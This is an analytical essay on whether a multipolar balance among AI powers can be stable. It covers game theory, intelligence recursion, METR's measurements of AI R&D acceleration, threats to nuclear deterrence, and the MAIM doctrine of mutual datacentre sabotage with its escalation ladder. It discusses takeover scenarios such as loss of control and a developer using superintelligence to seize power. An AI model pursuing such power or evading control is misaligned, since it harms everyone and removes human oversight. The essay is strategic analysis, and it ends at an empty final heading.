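# Can several rival AI powers coexist? Deterrence, nonproliferation and the conditions for a stable balance

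## What is a multipolar balance in AI, and who would take part?

A multipolar balance in artificial intelligence (AI) exists when several powers have frontier AI and none can dominate the others. The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the developers able to build them. The powers are mainly states, with the United States and China far ahead of the rest, although private companies build most of the systems.

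Developers train and run their models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which supply computing power, or compute. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A rival can therefore fall behind because it lacks chips, or catch up by stealing weights.

The balance matters because a state that reached superintelligence well before its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all of them. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One possible route to it is an intelligence recursion, in which AI research is fully automated and AI systems design their successors. None of this is certain. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal notes that some leaders of AI companies think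 superintelligence is possible within three to five years and that other researchers are more sceptical.

### What an equilibrium is

Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium when no party can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. For example, two states might each choose between racing towards superintelligence and holding back. Each cell below gives State A's payoff first and State B's second. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

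| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and end up in the bottom right-hand cell with 1 each. This is the only equilibrium in the table, because neither state can improve its result by changing course alone, yet both would prefer the top left cell. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. It shows that an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, since an arms race can be stable and still ruin everyone in it.

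If a state that races alone runs a serious risk of losing control of its own AI, the value of racing alone might drop from 4 to 2. Mutual restraint then becomes an equilibrium too, since a state that breaks it falls from 3 to 2. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium as well, so the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, with reading the AI race as a trust dilemma of this kind. They caution that the method identifies stable outcomes but does not predict what a rival will actually do. An equilibrium also holds only for a given set of payoffs, and these can change within a year if one state's chips or algorithms improve.

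### Existence, stability and desirability

Debates about a multipolar future often conflate three questions: whether several powers will have frontier AI, whether their balance would last, and whether a lasting balance would be good. An undated blog essay, *Paths to singleton*, separates the first two by allowing that a world of several AI powers could either persist or be a stage on the way to something else.

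In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of whether more than one AI power would survive. The leader ends up alone if it can prepare an attack in less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to build a defence. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10 days to build, a rival that is 15 days behind survives with five days to spare, but one that is 25 days behind does not. The model describes autonomous AI systems, but its arithmetic also applies roughly to states that use AI to build weapons.

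Whether a balance would be desirable depends on the alternative, which is usually a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. A singleton could end arms races, which a world of independent powers may be unable to do. But Bostrom wrote that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad", and no healthier neighbour would be left to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants.

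Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favor having several AI powers. They compare a single superintelligence, which has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, to a large population of superintelligences, 10 percent of which share them. Humanity would at least have some advocates in the population. But the comparison assumes that each system's values are independent of the others', and systems that companies build by similar methods may well fail in similar ways. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that long wars between AI systems could cause civilian casualties among humans. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, another essay sympathetic to the idea, lists further dangers, including the spread of biological and cyber weapons to many actors and a constant risk that someone will attempt a takeover.

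### From Bostrom's contrast to the Multipolar Strategy

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether a single AI project would get to dictate the future. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds to its definition that the holder can keep its position indefinitely. Bostrom used the term "multipolar scenario" for a world in which no single agent takes over, according to *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group.

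In Bostrom's account, the gap between the leading project and the next one decides whether one project dominates or several coexist. Leaders in the historical cases he looked at were ahead by a few months to a few years, a lead that matters far more when capability multiplies within weeks than when progress is slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose reply Grace published with her summary, doubted that a decisive gap would open. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Budgets have grown since then, and Segal puts private AI investment in the United States at more than $109 billion in 2024. Many firms share that sum, but the largest would still need a far smaller jump than the one Christiano described.

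Bostrom wrote mainly about projects. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, recast the problem as one between states. Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, the Multipolar Strategy, combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI chips, model weights and capabilities from spreading to more actors. Competitiveness includes measures such as making advanced chips at home. For deterrence, they rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

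Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with three strategies they reject. Supporters of the hands-off strategy want no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models, because they argue that restrictions would let China win and that AI favours defenders anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that attackers have the advantage where it matters most. An engineered pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and operators of power and water systems may leave old software unpatched for years or decades.

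The moratorium strategy would halt AI development, either immediately or once tests find a hazardous capability such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that militaries want these capabilities. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of secret work and keep developing AI.

Advocates of the monopoly strategy want one project to secure control of advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The strategy appeals because advanced AI could greatly speed up research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times the human pace; even if together they sped up research only tenfold, they would fit a decade of progress into a year. But satellites could easily spot the project's compound, rivals could attack it, and China would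 not wait passively for the United States to dictate terms or cause an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues say little about an international version, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, beyond noting that policymakers have shown less interest in it.

Their case against a moratorium also applies only to a voluntary halt that nobody can verify. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to first build the means to monitor and enforce a halt, so that they can stop development when they choose to. Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, they compare four scenarios that closely match the four strategies above. "Lock-in" in their ratings means the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

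| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These are judgements from an institute that regards loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Still, the bottom row is a reason for caution, because Barnett and Scher think threats of sabotage are safer than a national project in two respects but no less likely to lead to war.

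### The participants in late 2026

American companies lead, and Segal identifies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of new AI. By his figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Federal spending on non-defence AI research, roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, is small compared with what the companies spend. The government depends on them for knowledge as well as products, but relations have been rough. After a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while the armed forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

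China has less compute than the United States, but it trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, and its policy of military-civil fusion helps technologies such as AI reach the armed forces faster. It is less clear how much Beijing wants superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion in investment. But that is a company's plan, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race. According to Huxiu's Chinese-language summary (2026) of an essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Schmidt, the two countries have nearly opposite strengths and weaknesses: America has the best chips and models but a strained power grid, while China has ample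 electricity and manufacturing but no leading-edge chips.

A state can matter to the balance without having frontier AI. Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals but no frontier AI developer. Vladimir Putin met Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, at a summit that Gideon Rachman called both inconsequential and chilling in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). A nuclear power in this position has reason to fear AI that could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states losing ground might hand launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating nuclear retaliation, is a precedent.

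Middle powers such as the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope for an advantage in some part of the supply chain. None of them can match American or Chinese AI on its own, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Their dependence on American AI became plain in June 2026. Less than two weeks after Anthropic announced wider access to its Mythos model for institutions in fifteen partner countries, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions, but *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) expects tighter ones if progress accelerates. It advises middle powers to look for supply-chain chokepoints that would make the United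 States reluctant to cut them off.

### Why companies are not small states

States have no authority above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. No court can order China to open its datacentres, or protect China if the United States breaks a promise, so each state must rely on its own strength. Hendrycks and colleagues base their argument on this condition. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy.

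Companies already operate under the authority of governments. Google can rely on police and courts to protect its datacentres, so it does not need to threaten OpenAI's. The June orders showed how quickly a government can restrict two leading developers at once. Christiano argued in 2014 that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing the world's resources. American companies therefore count as one power for most purposes, even though they compete, as long as the US government can command them.

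The authority that keeps companies from behaving like states may not last, and it could fail when it is most needed. Segal warns that the leading companies understand their systems better than regulators do, so a breakthrough could catch the government unprepared. He adds that if a company reached superintelligence first, it might have the means to seize power.

### The conditions to test

Whether a balance among these powers can hold depends on five conditions:

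- The size of the lead. A small lead may leave rivals time to respond, and a large one may not. A power that expects its rival to pull ahead may consider a preventive attack, an attack made to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. The rival's promises are of little help, since a rising power cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.
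- Costs. Each power weighs the prize for winning against the price of coming second, of war and of losing control of an AI system. Threats change these sums in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes an act likely to fail, as a lock deters a thief; deterrence by punishment threatens costs beyond failure, as prison does.
- Concealment. Rivals can respond only to what they detect. The danger is breakout, a dash, often secret, from permitted activity to a decisive capability before anyone can react. A red line, a stated threshold whose crossing should trigger a response, is useless if a power can cross it unseen.
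- Resolve, meaning a state's willingness to bear the costs of carrying out a threat or of resisting one.
- The number of powers. Two powers have one relationship to manage and five have ten, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the need to satisfy more actors as a reason why coordination would become harder. Much therefore depends on whether the world can keep a limited frontier, one held to a few developers, to an agreed or enforced level of capability, or to both.

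## Would one developer's lead grow until it could dominate the others?

Leads in AI have so far been short. If they stay short, no power can dominate the rest, and a balance may last without threats. If a short lead can grow into a large one, rivals have reason to stop the leader early, and the balance will last only if someone enforces it. The outcome depends largely on how far AI speeds up AI research, and on whether a large lead in AI would bring military dominance.

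### How a lead could compound

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain how an intelligence recursion would work. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The process has four steps:

1. A developer builds an AI system that does research tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, faster and better than its staff.
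2. It runs many copies of the system, which enlarges its research workforce.
3. The larger workforce finds better algorithms, training data and training methods.
4. The developer uses these to build a better system. The new system takes over more of the research, and if it also runs more efficiently, the same chips support more copies. The cycle then starts again.

Chan and colleagues focus on software because a developer can use a better model almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's existing compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

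Suppose the leader automates its research six months before its rival and from then on works ten times as fast. In those six months it makes five years of progress at the old pace, while the rival reaches the point where the leader began. The lead, measured in years of progress at the old pace, is the gap in time multiplied by the speed-up. If automation only doubled the leader's speed, its lead would be one year.

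A six-month lead matters more when AI speeds up everything else, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of attack and defence times illustrates. Suppose that at human speed an attack takes 36 months to prepare and a defence takes 12. A rival that starts six months behind has its defence ready after 18 months, well before the attack. If AI makes both tasks ten times faster but the rival is still six months behind, the attack takes 3.6 months and the defence is ready only after 7.2, which is too late. This assumes that preparing the attack is mostly research, since AI would not shorten two years of building missiles to ten weeks.

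The tenfold speed is also an assumption. Discoveries get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so a growing workforce might only keep progress steady. Researchers describe this effect with r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress slows if r is below 1, stays steady if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed at that level after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

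The leader gains less at the start if the pace of progress rises gradually than it does in the simple example. In the table's scenario, the pace grows by a constant percentage each month, reaching ten times today's level after 18 months, and the rival follows the same path six months later. Progress is measured in years at today's pace, starting from the leader's position when it automates.

| Months after the leader automates | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
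|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 18 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

When the rival automates, it is about nine months of progress behind, a gap it might survive. A year later it is three and a half years behind. If the pace then levelled off, the gap would settle at five years once the rival reached the same speed. A rival with fewer chips might never reach that speed.

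### How much AI research AI already does

Automation moved quickly in 2026. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. At OpenAI, the average researcher now runs AI agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days each day, up from 0.5, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the AI gap between China and the US.

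Because more work does not necessarily mean more progress, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure progress directly. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

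The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. But public models may understate the change. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that one estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it includes Anthropic's more recent internal models.

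At double the pace, a six-month lead becomes one year of progress, as in the milder version of the example above. But Anthropic reached that pace while AI was completing only about a quarter of the work on its own.

Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI cannot yet design its successors without humans, and that reaching that point is not inevitable but could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

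Forecasts for full automation vary. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. A few months of data are a weak basis for such a forecast, since the rise from 1 to 26 percent may cover the tasks that were easiest to hand over. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated researcher by 2028, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026).

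In a pilot study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, forecasting experts estimated the chance that six years of progress would soon fit into two, tripling the pace. They put it at 18 percent, even assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. METR later found that the pace had doubled at one company while AI was still well short of that level, which suggests that the experts were too cautious.

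The main reason for doubt is that research includes work other than coding. If coding takes half of a team's time and nothing speeds up the other half, even instant coding would only double the team's output. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled a bottleneck of this kind, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced humans can complete in hours or days. Benchmarks may miss the bottleneck because they mainly cover software engineering and rarely test whether AI can come up with good research ideas and choose among them. Models are also outgrowing the tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

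### Why leads might stay short

For most of 2026, Chinese developers were catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). The state-run newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

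By early December, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap had grown from 4 points in January to 18, partly because the tests changed. The new version gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks for AI agents, on which Chinese models do worse. But part of the increase is real. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 to 18. Chinese models have also lost much of their price advantage. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 42 at a cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01.

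Points are hard to convert into time. Eighteen points is about three months of progress at the recent American rate, but well over a year and a half at the recent Chinese rate. Neither rate is reliable over so short a period, because scores jump whenever a company releases a model. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. All these figures describe released models, and the leading American companies use stronger ones internally.

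Fast following is the main reason to expect the gap to remain a matter of months, because a follower knows which methods worked and can skip the failures. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes three frontier champions in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China that take turns at the front. A setback at one Chinese company therefore matters less than a setback at one of the three American ones.

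But how closely rivals can follow depends partly on what the leader does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, espionage and training on the outputs of American models. Followers that rely on derived capability can stay close while the leader sells access to its best systems. If the leader kept those systems in-house during recursive self-improvement, these followers would have much less to copy.

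Research also faces limits that adding AI researchers cannot remove. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, so a developer with a six-month lead could complete only two in sequence, although it could keep improving an existing model after training. Developers also need compute for experiments. If those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think nobody yet has the data to settle this. Developers are also running out of human-written text on the internet. Models can learn coding and mathematics from their own attempts because computers can check them quickly, but biology may depend on slower feedback from the real world.

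A shortage of compute would slow the leader's recursive self-improvement, but it would probably slow a rival with less compute even more. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times what the Chinese company DeepSeek has. Compute limits therefore reduce the chance of a sudden leap, but they don't make a balance between equals more likely. The outlook is worse for middle powers. Segal warns that they will never catch up if frontier AI continues to need enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital and can also improve itself rapidly.

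Finally, a state gains little from AI that its institutions cannot use. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews conducted for OpenAI with senior American security officials and experts, many of whom called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Slow adoption by the leading state gives rivals time to catch up before its advantage in the laboratory reaches the battlefield. It protects them less against cyberattacks, which need few new institutions and no new factories.

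### Would a large lead bring military dominance?

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that one developer could dominate the others. Even a much stronger state cannot simply dictate terms to rivals that have a second-strike capability, meaning they could still retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack on their arsenals. Goldstein and Salib therefore argue in Lawfare that the most important strategic question is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, breaks nuclear deterrence, rather than who builds it first.

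Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described three ways in which AI might break it, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice:

- AI could help a state find all of a rival's nuclear weapons and destroy them in a first strike.
- It could help disable the networks through which leaders make nuclear decisions and send orders to their forces.
- It could improve missile defences until retaliation was no longer a credible threat.

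A disarming nuclear first strike is extremely difficult. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay carried by AI Frontiers and the Foundation for American Innovation, lists what an attacker would have to do at the same time. The attacker would have to prevent the victim from launching its missiles on warning of the attack, track every missile submarine in real time, and destroy all the submarines within minutes, since a single one can launch hundreds of warheads. Against China or Russia, it would also have to find mobile launchers that disperse during a crisis. Today no attacker has the information, or missiles fast and precise enough, to do all this.

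AI might make submarines easier to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress at the old pace. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners expected by the end of that submarine's service. Superconductors that work at higher temperatures could contribute by making very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. AI shows some promise in the search for such materials, but Pruet and colleagues know of no confirmed breakthrough. An attacker would also need time to build the detectors and spread them across the oceans, and rivals might notice.

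Command systems are also hard to disable, because a state can physically isolate them from outside networks and leave a cyberattack no easy way in. Delaney writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that even an early superintelligence might struggle to disarm a nuclear power before the victim noticed and acted. He considers an attack in which tiny drones block missile launchers with small explosions, and expects that it would still leave potentially dozens of warheads ready for use. A missile defence against those warheads would need large numbers of interceptors and sensors, which software research alone cannot produce.

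An attacker must therefore succeed almost completely and be confident of this in advance, because it cannot rehearse the attack. That makes a disarming strike a poor bet for a leader only a year or two ahead. A leader five or ten years ahead might have options that nobody can assess today. A rival's fears may also matter before the leader has any such option. Delaney gives about a 70 percent probability that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, or its ruling party, if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

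An AI lead could still bring large advantages below the nuclear level. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning, where an attractive move can be a trap that turns out badly several decisions later. If only one side's AI searches far enough ahead to detect such traps, that side can set traps the other cannot avoid. A modest difference in compute might then have a sudden effect, once it lets one side search past the depth at which traps usually lie.

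In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that having AGI does not automatically make a country dominant. He sets out five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China, and they can reduce a state's influence as well as increase it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly warns that even "wonder weapons", such as a cyberattack that disarms an enemy completely, would leave in place several of the constraints that keep powerful states from turning military strength into the political results they want.

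### Would anyone get far enough ahead?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any state will gain a large enough lead in AI to dominate the others. They give three reasons. AI may improve without a sudden jump, as it did between 2022 and 2025, when China was only about six months behind. A rival could steal the leader's model weights. And states can probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate even if they fall behind in AI.

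Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a lead of only months today offers little reassurance, because a state that began a recursion first could expand its research so much that it reached superintelligence and left its rivals far behind. Most frontier companies are planning for this, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot base their security on the hope that those companies are wrong.

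Both sides agree that the gap in capability is what matters, but they disagree about whether a short lead in time will produce a large gap in capability. Evidence from 2026 has weakened Wildeford and Delaney's first reason, because progress at Anthropic has sped up and the gap with the best Chinese models has recently grown. Their argument about theft holds only while the leader's security is poor, and Delaney himself notes that China might lack the compute to compete even if it had the same models. The argument about nuclear forces has held up best, because AI still has to overcome submarines, mobile launchers and isolated networks in the physical world.

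Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. But that time would also let rivals automate their own research, steal weights or disperse their nuclear forces, each of which makes a decisive lead less likely. Delaney writes that China may not notice in time if progress is too fast, and that the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if it is too slow. Threats of sabotage are therefore both useful and feasible only at intermediate speeds.

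## How would threats of sabotage hold rivals back, and from what?

A state whose rival is close to superintelligence faces two dangers. The rival might use its AI to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the AI, which would then threaten other countries too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base MAIM, their proposed regime of mutual sabotage, on these dangers. A government that accepts their argument has a reason to stop the project whether or not the rival can control its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the leading state's allies would have grounds for concern, since a loss of control would threaten them too.

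Nobody's survival is at stake, however, if the rival keeps control of its AI and that AI is only slightly better than everyone else's. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, accepts that states have less reason to attack if they are confident the gap will stay small. The commenter also counts stealing model weights as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

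Threats of sabotage can deter a government if it expects rivals to carry them out. If it believes they will disable its project before completion, it can expect to spend a fortune and get no superintelligence, so it may decide not to try. Rivals facing the same threat may do the same. This is mainly deterrence by denial, since the main penalty is failure.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, a sequence in which each step is more severe than the one before:

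1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, which quietly slows the project or spoils its results.
3. Overt cyberattacks on datacentres or the systems that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on datacentres, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a last resort.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

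David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons for an escalation ladder. The target gets a chance to back down at each step, and the attacker can find out whether a mild measure is enough before trying a harsher one.

The top step, an attack on a port or a power grid, punishes the state running an AI project, whereas damage to the project itself denies the state success. According to Abecassis, strategists often regard denial, where it is credible, as more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. MAIM is therefore safest when covert sabotage and cyberattacks work reliably. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to MAIM, suggests that both might stop working, because AI could improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage infeasible and developers could learn to resist cyberattacks. States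 could then threaten only missile strikes, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

### Is MAIM already the default?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, mainly because sabotage is easier than defence. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that frontier datacentres contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Most developers have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix these weaknesses would fall behind competitors that did not. The standoff would therefore need no treaty, as long as governments recognised how vulnerable they were.

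So far there is little sign that threats of sabotage hold rivals back. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same three authors, forecasts MAIM's arrival: "we expect it will become the default regime" as nations wake up to the possibility. In a 2025 Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks told Kevin Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later and did not think the idea was yet on China's radar. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments see AI training as a normal, legitimate activity and missile strikes on datacentres as unacceptable. Abecassis asks why, if the logic is so compelling, nobody sees threats or sabotage today beyond export controls.

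A datacentre's vulnerability deters its owner only if the owner expects an attack. Calling mutual threats the "default" makes most sense as a conditional claim that if governments came to see superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues do, they would start to threaten each other's projects, whether or not anyone had planned it. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not calling on any state to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default as "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states strike when they see fit, and present their proposals as a way to make it safer.

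### Measures to steady the standoff

The model for these proposals is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would build missile defences, strike first and then block the weakened retaliation. They agreed to limit such defences, which kept both countries vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to deliberately preserve their mutual vulnerability too. But the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, when it no longer thought the treaty served its interests.

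One measure is for each side to know the other's escalation ladder in advance. If Beijing knows that Washington would answer certain AI projects with a cyberattack, it is less likely to mistake the cyberattack for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to get better at disabling projects by cyberattack, so that they have an alternative to missiles.

Another is to build datacentres in remote places. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, when planners shifted from aiming missiles at cities to aiming them at military bases. He told Frazier that a state could stop a datacentre by disabling the power plant beside it, and that this would do much more harm if the plant also supplied a city. A remote site would put fewer residents at risk, but an attack could still harm people who depend on the datacentre's services. Delaney warns that AI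 infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as more aggressive than the attacker intended.

The most unusual measure is a promise not to harden AI projects against attack. If one state started moving its datacentres into bunkers, rivals might conclude that it was preparing a breakout and that they had to act before the bunkers were finished. One suggestion, in the comment in defence of MAIM, is that a state could threaten to sabotage any large underground datacentre, which would make hardening itself a red line. Hendrycks opposes trying to secure American developers' information against a superpower because he thinks it would take many years, damage competitiveness and make the standoff less stable.

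But the same developers have to keep their model weights away from terrorists and criminals. Barnett and Scher describe the resulting target as security strong enough to stop theft by non-state actors, yet weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other. That range is narrow, and it will probably move as AI makes both hacking and defence more powerful. A company that improves its security for ordinary commercial reasons could leave the range unintentionally. Delaney's list of policies for people who favour MAIM includes not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, a choice few companies would make on their own.

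Inspections would help states tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a state might otherwise attack a datacentre that only runs consumer services. They cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. They suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect a datacentre and report whether it complied with the rules without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will rush to build such systems without a strong reason, but they expect the threat of sabotage to provide one.

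### How the standoff would end

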